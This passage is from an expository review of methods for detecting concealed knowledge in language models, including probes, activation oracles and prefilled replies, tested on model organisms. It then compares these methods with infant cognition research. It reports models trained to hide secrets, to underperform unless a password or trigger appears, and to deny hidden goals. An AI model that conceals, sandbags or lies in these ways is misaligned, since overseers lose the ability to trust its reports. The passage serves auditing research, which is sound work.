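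Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders for 500 steps, and every test score rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind answers to maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers also rewarded claims that another model judged true. Doing this for 50 steps at the end made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

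### What an oracle learns not to report

Verbalisers can also leave out information that is available to them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), the target models were versions of Qwen3-8B that gave hints about a secret word but avoided saying it. Training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at finding that model's word. The table shows how often each oracle recovered the word from the models trained entirely on this game.

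| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle probably failed because it had learned to ignore the secret word, which left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was rarely relevant to the questions. A linear probe could still decode the word from the oracle's own activations when the oracle failed to say it. Removing parts of the oracle's extra training suggested that the failure came from its middle and later layers.

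Probes also identified the secret word almost perfectly from the target models' activations. The comparison with the oracles is unfair, because a probe trained on labelled examples only has to choose among five known words, whereas an oracle has to choose from the whole vocabulary. The probes may also have distinguished the fine-tuned models from one another, since examples from the same models appeared in both training and testing. Within those limits, a probe can show that information is present even when a verbaliser fails to report it, but only if someone already suspects what to look for.

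Using both methods also saves computation. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one projection per activation. An auditor could therefore use descriptions of a few activations to form a hypothesis, then train a probe to test it on the rest.

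## Tests on models built to know something and not say it

When a probe marks a model's denial as false, an auditor usually can't check whether the probe or the model is right. Researchers therefore test detection methods on cases where they already know the hidden content. Many of these cases are model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait, such as a secret or a habit of answering wrongly. Prompting an ordinary model to contradict what it knows is quicker than training one. Researchers can also record a model's answer when it has no reason to hide it, and then give the model a reason to hide it.

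### Wrong answers whenever Bob appears

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, one model's mistake is to add one to the first digit of the true sum, so with "Bob" it accepts 22 + 59 = 91. Another model, also with "Bob", places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it is in the Eastern one.

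The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. On prompts with Bob, the two differ. Probes in the middle layers usually still returned the correct answer when the model's output was wrong, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the output instead. Early layers contained little signal of any kind.

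An auditor with only trusted examples couldn't see this difference between the layers, so Mallen and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing a layer from those examples alone. It picks the earliest layer whose AUROC on them exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer's AUROC is 0.90, the rule picks the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

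$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on the wrong answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, closed 89% of the gap between them. It uses the activations for both possible answers to a question.

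In a harder test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then classified the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

| Probe | Share of the gap closed on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
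| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

CCS needs no labels, so it can train on questions that nobody can answer. But training on them made it much worse, which removes its main advantage. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions for one model, Mistral 7B, CCS's score fell from 67% to about zero, while ordinary logistic regression improved slightly.

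Some of the prompts ask what the named person thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. A model that has learned how Bob answers can answer these questions accurately, so its output is hardly a lie. The experiment is better evidence that the middle layers represent both the fact and Bob's view of it. The design may also favour the probes, because the same fine-tuning trained each model to work out the correct answer whenever it saw Alice's name.

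### Secrets that come out when someone starts the sentence

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model built to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Prompting and methods that examine the model's internals both recovered the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two approaches on three kinds of secret.

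| Secret | Base model | Evidence that the model had learned it |
|---|---|---|
| A word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Gemma 2 9B | Asked to hint at any word, it chooses this one |
| An instruction in the prompt, written in the Base64 code | Llama 3.3 70B | It follows new coded instructions |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | It answers questions whose correct answer depends on gender |

A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from one exchange. In some trials it also received internal evidence, either the top tokens from the logit lens or descriptions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into a few active components. On ordinary conversations, this evidence improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kinds of evidence from the model before it learned the secret gave little or no help, so the improvement came from information about the secret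 and not just from the extra text.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, simple prompting did better. The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Internal methods also did better than the exchange alone in those two settings, but by less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word.

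According to Cywiński and colleagues, a model can refuse a direct question about its secret without retrieving it, so the secret is often absent from the model's activations. No lens or probe can detect knowledge stored in a model's parameters until an input brings it into an activation. An auditor therefore has to choose prompts that the model needs the secret to answer, such as a request for a hint.

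### Picking the right option out of a line-up

Forensic psychologists use the concealed information test to check whether a suspect recognises details of a crime, without relying on a confession. Suppose the police know that a thief took a watch. They mention a ring, a camera, a watch and a necklace to a suspect and measure the bodily response to each. A consistently stronger response to the watch suggests that the suspect recognises it.

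Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The method saves the activation $x$ at the last token of each option and compares the right option with the distractors:

$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\big(x_{q,\text{right}}-\bar x_{q,\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly when nothing leads it to hide the answer, and $\bar x_{q,\text{wrong}}$ is the average activation over the distractors. If the right option's activation is $(3,1)$ and the distractors average $(1,1)$, that question contributes the difference, $(2,0)$. For a new question, the readout is the option whose activation has the largest projection onto $w$.

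Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs neither an honest copy of the model nor a separate collection of true statements. It still needs the right answers to the questions in $K$ as labels, although ten questions were enough for 82% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B. A variant without those labels uses the main axis along which a question's options differ. It was almost as accurate on general exam questions (81.2%, against 82.5%), but choosing among the possible axes still relied on labels.

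When a prompt instructed eight models to contradict what they knew, the readout found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In Gemma 2 9B, the readout's accuracy in the early layers was the same as on questions the model couldn't answer. It rose to 85% at layer 24 of 43 and fell back near the output.

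Having more than two options is important because, with only two, the right answer is always the opposite of the lie, and a probe can succeed by reading the output and reversing it. One such probe scored 98.5% but dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The comparison of options passed the same check.

The readout also worked on models that had learned to hide their abilities, and it distinguished them from models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge.

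| Model | Right option found | Found on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by other researchers to need a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after unlearning (85% before) | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after unlearning (85% before) | 36% | 35% |

A low score after unlearning shows only that the model no longer retrieves the answer when given the question. The knowledge may remain, and Dingeto acknowledges that light further training can restore some of it. Cywiński and colleagues' results with the secret word have the same limit.

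Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the direction. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The readout can also provide information that the output does not. In one test on Gemma, an output-based detector's AUROC for spotting concealed answers fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model became more confident in its wrong answers, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95.

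### An answer given freely and then dropped

The concealed information test relies on the correct answer, so it can't track a mistaken belief. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) started from the model's own answer instead. They asked exam questions in a neutral setting and kept only those that a model answered with the same letter in all ten attempts. They then added a hint, presented as coming from an answer key, to pressure the model to switch. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to collect both responses that kept the first answer and responses that abandoned it for the same question. They discarded responses that mentioned the key and, in the main test, hid the written reasoning from the probes. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

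Their probes judge whether the final answer differs from the model's first answer, but don't return the first answer itself. The researchers add the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and compare a probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". They had trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, most of which contained enough information to tell whether the model's last statement was false. The probe design that did best in this test was a small transformer that combines activations from several tokens and six layers.

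On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, this probe separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly, but the models' own scores for "Yes" and "No" did about as well. The probe had a clear advantage only on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and two of the Nemotron-3 models. So in the larger Qwen models, the information was already in the output scores, as Villuri and colleagues found for logic questions.

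The answer key given as a hint may have changed the model's belief about the correct answer, as the expert user may have done in the sycophancy test by Ying and colleagues. The model would have answered differently without the key whether or not its belief changed, so the follow-up question can't distinguish the two cases. Success therefore suggests that the model represents the hint's influence, but doesn't show that it still believes its first answer. A probe might also just detect that the answer matches the hint. Including hints that agree with the first answer would test for that.

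### Whether a planted secret is easier to find

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave traces throughout a model's activations, even where the secret is irrelevant. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier draft of their work, where they trained the secret-word models without any unrelated conversations and this made the internal methods "unrealistically effective". They then added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones. But each secret still came from a single round of training, and they warn that a secret a model acquires more naturally may be spread more widely.

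Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned most of the quirky models by training small additions to their parameters. When they adjusted all the parameters instead, the best probe closed 69% of the gap on hard questions, down from 76%.

Several of these tests don't plant the knowledge. The quirky models and the models in the concealed information test learned most of the relevant facts, such as where cities are, in their ordinary training, and the researchers added only the habit of not stating them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case in which they had planted nothing, the false answers that models developed in China give to politically sensitive questions. Their probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the researchers used only clearly false and clearly truthful answers, and the probes may have detected official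 phrasing rather than what the model believes.

Cooney found that secrets can also be harder to detect when a model learns them through training than when a prompt supplies them. A probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt supplied a secret about the user's gender, but a median of 0.65 across the models trained to keep secrets.

### How anyone knows what the model believes

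Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model trained to state a falsehood may do so by reflex, without holding any contrary belief, just as a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, whereas in openly fictional scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. An experimenter who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore mark a probe wrong for correctly detecting that the model believed it.

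Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of this uncertainty. But Smith and colleagues point out that these labels cover only deception that the model puts into words, so a probe could pass by recognising those words.

Cooney surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to hide beliefs and found little evidence that most of them held those beliefs. On new tasks, the version of Cywiński and colleagues' model trained to treat the user as female still treated the user as male 23% of the time. In Cooney's 13 replacement models, the belief appears in the reasoning. Those with a hidden belief about gender also apply it to tasks outside their training, such as choosing French word endings, in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

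This check is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method already detects. A second model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, in part because the researchers chose examples whose reasoning showed the belief.

Still, we also infer people's beliefs from what they do, and the inference is strong when one belief explains behaviour across many unrelated tasks. Random labelling errors lower a good probe's score, so a misleadingly high score would require a systematic error, such as the experimenter labelling a reflex as a belief and the probe detecting that reflex. Doubtful labels therefore make a probe's failures harder to interpret than its successes.

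Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of Cooney's organisms and one of their own, asking each whether it had a particular hidden goal. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, although the models' own output scores again did about as well. For a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English, the AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has such a goal when someone simply asks, so the label may be wrong. If researchers could reject the label whenever a probe disagreed with it, no result would ever count against the probe, but this explanation could be tested. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

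Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally for customers on a free plan. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers, even though the model's parameters and the denial were the same. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving a free customer. If so, a label that records what the model knows, but not in which context, would wrongly count the denials to free customers as lies the probe missed.

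## Comparison with what infants know before they speak

Unlike a model trained to keep a secret, a five-month-old can't speak at all, so developmental psychologists infer what infants know from where they look and for how long. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much knowledge such indirect measures reveal, and parts of that argument apply almost unchanged to neural networks.

### Longer looks at impossible events

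In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in the screen's path, and the screen hid the box as it rose. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung through the full half circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had just grown bored with that movement.

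Karen Wynn applied the same logic to number in 1992. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage, then a screen came up to hide it and a hand added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, there was either one doll or two. In other trials, the hand removed one of two dolls, or the screen dropped to show either two dolls or three. The infants generally looked longer at the wrong number. The table shows which outcome they should look at longer under each of three explanations.

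| Event | Outcomes compared | Expecting the right number | Preferring the number seen first | Preferring more dolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 − 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 | No difference | 3 |

Only the expectation of the right number predicts the whole pattern by itself, but infants could have both of the simpler preferences. And an infant who remembers each hidden doll would notice a missing one without doing arithmetic.

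Psychologists call explanations of this kind "lean" and those that credit infants with reasoning "rich". In 1998, Marshall Haith argued that researchers had been too quick to prefer rich explanations, because perception and a fading memory of the hidden object might account for the differences in looking time.

### False beliefs before the age of four

The dispute is sharper over knowledge of other people's minds. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* describes the classic spoken test. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a green one. Children have to say where Maxi will look when he returns. They start to answer correctly at around age four.

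Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used a false-belief task without words. An actor hid a toy, and in some trials the toy moved while she was away. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, the infants looked longer when she searched where the toy really was than when she searched where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

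Leslie (2005), in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, wrote that the result, if correct, strongly supports the idea that concepts of mental states come from a specialised mechanism that matures in the second year of life. Ruffman and Perner (2005) objected in a reply, *Do infants really understand false belief?*, that an infant might simply have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that children could pass some of these tasks by tracking only whether the other person knows something. They also ask whether infants and four-year-olds have much the same knowledge and differ mainly in their ability to express it. Researchers ask nearly the same question about a model whose activations contain an answer that its text doesn't.

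Later work has cast doubt on a different measure, anticipatory looking. In Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), two-year-olds watched a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes, each below a small window. The researchers recorded which window the children looked at before an agent reached through to get the ball. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), whose team included two of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 toddlers in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the agent's action. If a child isn't predicting the action, where she looks can't show what belief a prediction would rest on, so the result is stronger evidence against the method than against toddlers' knowledge.

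Other studies have had similar results. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 25-month-olds either looked at both doors about equally or favoured the wrong one, depending on how the researchers scored their gaze. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) followed children from age two to four and found that they predicted a person's actions from the person's goal, but the evidence that they also used the person's false belief was mixed.

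The ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same experiment, tested a simpler distinction. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) examined whether people's anticipatory looks differ depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The looks of 703 adults clearly differed. Those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated actions from goals. The preprint, which has not yet passed peer review, does not establish whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to bring it out.

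These results don't directly refute Onishi and Baillargeon, who measured how long infants looked after an event rather than where they looked before it. Findings about infants can also be replicated. Schuwerk and Rakoczy cite a multi-laboratory study of more than 2,500 infants that confirmed infants' preference for the way adults talk to babies. But the evidence that infants represent false beliefs is now much weaker than it seemed in 2007.

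### Categories in the brain at two months

Brain imaging can detect distinctions that infants' looking behavior doesn't yet show. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants while they watched 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. After discarding data spoiled by head movements, they had results from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults.

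For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were across different people. If a region groups pictures by category, two cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a tree. The researchers correlated the table of similarities with an idealised table in which, for example, all animals resemble each other and differ from everything else. They corrected for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't train a classifier that could memorise the labels.

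| Distinction in the ventral visual cortex | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large or small inanimate object | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Infants' looking behaviour doesn't reflect these distinctions until about ten months. The brain measure therefore detects them some eight months before the behavioural one.

The word "category" can suggest more than the data support. In every age group, the rubber duck was grouped with the animals, so the region seems to respond to looking like an animal rather than to being alive. The infants' patterns also matched those of an image-recognition network better after the network was trained than before, even when it was trained without labels. Visual features that a network can learn from pictures alone may therefore be enough to produce the grouping. As with a probe, finding the distinction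 in the brain doesn't show that the infant uses it.

### Children who know more than they say

Older children can also show knowledge in their gestures that is missing from their speech. In 1986, Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied children of about five to eight who were learning that pouring water into a container of a different shape doesn't change the amount. Some children said that the amount had changed because one container was taller, while their hands indicated how wide the containers were, which was the half of the explanation that they left out. Children who often produced such mismatches benefited more from instruction than children whose gestures and speech agreed, so the mismatch was a sign that they were ready to learn.

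In Annette Karmiloff-Smith's theory of representational redescription, a child first masters a task with knowledge that works only inside the procedure for that task. The child's mind then re-encodes this knowledge in more general forms that other mental processes can use and the child can eventually put into words. Performance can get worse for a while during this change. In one of her studies, four-year-olds balanced unevenly weighted blocks by feel, six-year-olds often failed because they believed that things balance in the middle, and eight-year-olds succeeded again.

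In 1993, Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied this theory to neural networks and argued that the networks of the time never got past the first stage. A researcher could analyse a trained network's hidden units and find neat categories there, but the network couldn't use those categories for anything other than the task it had learned.

### What carries over

Two measures of what the same child knows can give different results, and so can two measures of what the same model knows. Comparing infant measures with model measures that work in similar ways is more useful than comparing infants with middle layers.

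| Measure in people | What it records | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time | A reaction to something unexpected | Perplexity, the model's surprise at a text |
| Brain imaging | Patterns that a researcher analyses | A probe or lens applied to activations |
| Gesture | A second form of expression alongside speech | A second output, such as the score for "Yes" behind a written "No" |
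| Speech | What the person states | The model's written answer |

The closest equivalent to a looking-time result, obtained without a probe, came from the classical Chinese language model. It assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history, but seldom wrote that it was unsure.

Both fields also have the same dispute over rich and lean readings. A probe for truth may be detecting what most people would say, much as an infant who seems to understand beliefs may be following a rule about where people search. Researchers in both fields respond by designing tests where the two readings predict different results, such as Wynn's comparison of two dolls with three or the tests of truth probes on sentences containing "not". But it is usually easy to think of another lean reading afterwards. After failed replications, researchers who study infants learned to fix their predictions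 in advance and share one procedure across laboratories. Researchers who work on probes could do the same.

Infant research has no counterpart to interventions on a network's representations, since no one can change an infant's representation of two dolls into one of three. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe being able to swap one concept for another inside a working mind as a dream for neuroscientists.

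### Where the analogy fails

"Preverbal" is the wrong description of most latent knowledge in language models, because the models already have the words. A two-month-old who distinguishes cats from trees has no word for either, whereas a language model learned about cats entirely from text and has a row for "cat" in its unembedding before it processes a prompt. When its middle layers represent a concept that its answer leaves out, the model has a word for the concept but doesn't output it at that point.

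Anything a lens reads is already tied to a word, which makes the comparison with infants even harder. Better candidates for wordless knowledge are things the lens misses, such as the record of line length that Claude uses to break a line in the right place. Even this has only a limited likeness to what infants know, because Claude can state the length when asked.

Another difference is that an infant develops over months, and each experience changes the brain that processes the next, while a network's layers process an input in a single pass with fixed parameters. Moving from layer 10 to layer 30 is more like the fraction of a second in which a person recognises a face. The human data also give little support for treating depth as a stand-in for age. O'Doherty and colleagues found categories in the infants' ventral cortex before they appeared in a lateral region that processes objects at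 an earlier stage, so the brain doesn't mature in the order in which it processes a picture.

Training is the proper counterpart of development. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, probed saved copies of a speech network as it learned English. They looked for a projection $B$ of the activations in which the distance between two items matches the distance that linguists assign to them:

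$$\lVert (h_i-h_j)B\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

$d_{ij}$ is the number of differences in how the mouth forms two vowels, or the number of steps between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree. The structure of speech sounds emerged first, then some structure in word meanings, then grammar. Each step required roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Children also learn to tell speech sounds apart before they master grammar.

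The middle step is doubtful, because networks trained on music or background noise scored about as well on word meanings as those trained on English. Words that are close in meaning can also sound alike, as "dog" and "hunting dog" do. The network also needed about a billion words, counting repetitions, to learn the structure of speech sounds, whereas a child hears about ten million in the first year. Orhan and colleagues put the gap in data at between 100 and 10,000 times across the speech and text models. A shared order of learning need not mean that networks and children learn in a similar way. It might reflect how language is built, since grammar depends on words and words depend on sounds.

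Looking-time studies also differ from probing because they measure something the infant does, though psychologists disagree about what a longer look means. A researcher computes a probe's output, and the model may never act on the information the probe finds. Brain imaging of infants has the same weakness, so the objection applies to the method rather than to models in particular. Researchers have found hidden content in both infants and models, and the evidence in both cases would be stronger if behaviour later reflected that content. Infants' behaviour roughly does, since their looking begins to reflect animacy at around ten months. Some networks also show abilities in their internals before ordinary prompts bring them out, but only during training.

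### A word on the tip of the tongue

A trained language model is more like an adult who temporarily can't express something they know than like an infant. In a 1966 study, Roger Brown and David McNeill read people definitions of rare words such as "sextant". Some people felt sure they knew the word but couldn't produce it. They could often give its first letter or number of syllables, and they recognised the word when they heard it.

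Gekhman and colleagues used the human "tip of the tongue" state as a comparison for right answers that a probe ranked first but the model never produced. The failure to retrieve a stored item looks similar. Recognition is a weaker match, because the probe identified the right answer, and the model's own judgement was less accurate in the Volvo example. The experiment did not test for a feeling of knowing or for partial knowledge. A simple follow-up would be to ask the model for the first letter of the answers it never produces. If it did much better than on questions where the probe also fails, that would support the comparison.

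Dehaene and Naccache propose looking in Claude's J-space for the feeling of knowing, along with confidence and error detection. They mention an early result in which "damn" and other words related to failure appear there after the model breaks an instruction to suppress a thought. That would suggest noticing a mistake rather than sensing that an answer can be recalled.

Gesture mismatch is comparable to a different set of cases. The child can already speak and conveys one message in words and another in gesture at the same time, with no outside classifier involved. The small Qwen model that always answered "YES" was similar, because its scores were more informative than its answers. A few worked examples made it much more accurate, which resembles the readiness to learn that Church and Goldin-Meadow observed. But the examples mostly shifted the model's threshold, whereas a child who learns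 to mention width has learned to explain something. A better test would be whether brief training helps most on the questions with the largest gap between scores and answers.

Neither comparison covers knowledge that only a probe can find. Its human counterpart is a pattern in a brain scan that the person can't report and doesn't act on, and psychologists don't usually call that knowledge.

Current models also complicate the contrast that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith drew. Dehaene and Naccache describe Claude's record of line length as moving from automatic use to being accessible on demand, which is close to what the networks of 1993 supposedly couldn't do. This still isn't redescription in the original sense, because children in that theory re-encode what they have mastered and keep the result, whereas answering a question doesn't change Claude's parameters.

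### A network that learned from one child's recordings

The analogy works best for a network that has concepts outside its vocabulary. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained such a network, called CVCL, on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training set paired 600,285 still images with 37,500 transcribed utterances that adults addressed to the child. The network learned to match images with what someone was saying at the time, so it could connect a picture with a word only if that word was in the transcripts.

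Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for other concepts in the part of CVCL that processes images. Their method assigns a word to each unit (a single number in the network's activations).

1. Show the network a large set of pictures and record how strongly each unit responds to each one.
2. Have CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet, score how well each picture matches each of 30,427 words.
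3. Label each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's responses across all the pictures.
4. To test "rug", find the unit that best matches the word, show the network four pictures with one rug among them, and choose the picture to which that unit responds most.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 25%.

| Network and method | Words in the transcripts | Words not in the transcripts |
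|---|---|---|
| CVCL, matching pictures to words | 36.2 | Not possible |
| CVCL, labelled units | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Network trained on the same video without any text, labelled units | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| CLIP, labelled units | 91.6 | 88.7 |

Units in CVCL distinguish rugs, helmets and staplers about as well as they distinguish things the child heard named. The network trained without text does equally well, so its categories must have come from the images. This result is the most useful for the comparison with infants because the network, like a two-month-old, has no words.

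Several features of the design inflate the results. Ke and colleagues labelled the units partly with pictures from the collection they used for the test, so they chose each unit for its response to similar or even identical pictures. The test also covers only objects for which they found a unit, slightly less than half of the 200 types in the collection. The labelling method still found units for about 28% of the types in a version of CVCL with random weights, so some labels must be chance matches from searching through thousands of words and many units. The division between words the network received and words it did not is also unclear, since "ceilingfan" counts as a word it never received although "fan" is on the list of words it did.

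Ke and colleagues also report that people learn the words outside CVCL's vocabulary later than those inside it, at an average age of 6.8 years rather than 5.0. They take this as a sign that visual understanding comes before the word. But adults talking to a child under two use words that children learn early, so the difference would appear whatever the network had learned.

CVCL has a unit that responds more to rugs than to most other things, but the word "rug" comes from CLIP, a second network with a far larger vocabulary. Similarly, a psychologist who describes a two-month-old's brain as grouping "animals" supplies a word the infant doesn't have. No one has altered these units to see whether the rest of the network relies on them, so of the four claims, the evidence supports only the claim that the concepts are decodable. Ke and colleagues had no access to the recordings, so they couldn't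 check how often the child had seen a rug.

### A comparison with adult awareness

Dehaene and Naccache compare Claude with adults instead of infants. They and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory, from which Gurnee and colleagues took the term "workspace". According to this theory, people can report what they are aware of because the brain broadcasts it to several systems, including speech. Content can be fully conscious even if the person never says it.

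Anthropic invited their article and published it with other responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their exchanges with the researchers led to new experiments, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft. They are well placed to judge the likeness to their own theory, but they aren't detached observers.

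They see the J-space as similar to the brain's workspace because its content is reportable, limited in amount, widely connected and usable for many purposes, while routine processing happens elsewhere. Reportability is weak evidence of this similarity, because Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space by it. The division between deliberate and routine processing is more informative, and one of the experiments that the exchange prompted tests it well. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, Claude could still name the implied country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. According to the theory, people also need conscious control to hold back an obvious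 response.

Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that models, like people, can give reports that don match the processing behind their behavior. A visual illusion can change how large an object looks to people, and what they say about it, while the hand that reaches for it may not be fooled. They compare this with earlier work at Anthropic, in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

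The differences they list are substantial.

| | Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing once a stimulus is strong enough | Abrupt switches between interpretations, but the full pattern is not yet shown |
| Capacity | Three or four items in most estimates | About 25 tokens, which may amount to about six distinct ideas |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised cells with long connections | Directions in the same units that carry everything else |
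| Activity over time | Loops that sustain themselves without input | One forward pass for each token |
| Access to the past | Memory of events, which changes the brain | All earlier tokens available at once, with no lasting change |

Dehaene and Naccache think that two features of the model partly make up for the missing loops. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in mental arithmetic, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The lack of lasting change is harder to make up for. A conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections, and they conclude that Claude probably has no sense of a continuous self. For the same reason, Claude can't learn to express something in one conversation and build on it in the next, as children do when they find words for what their gestures already showed.
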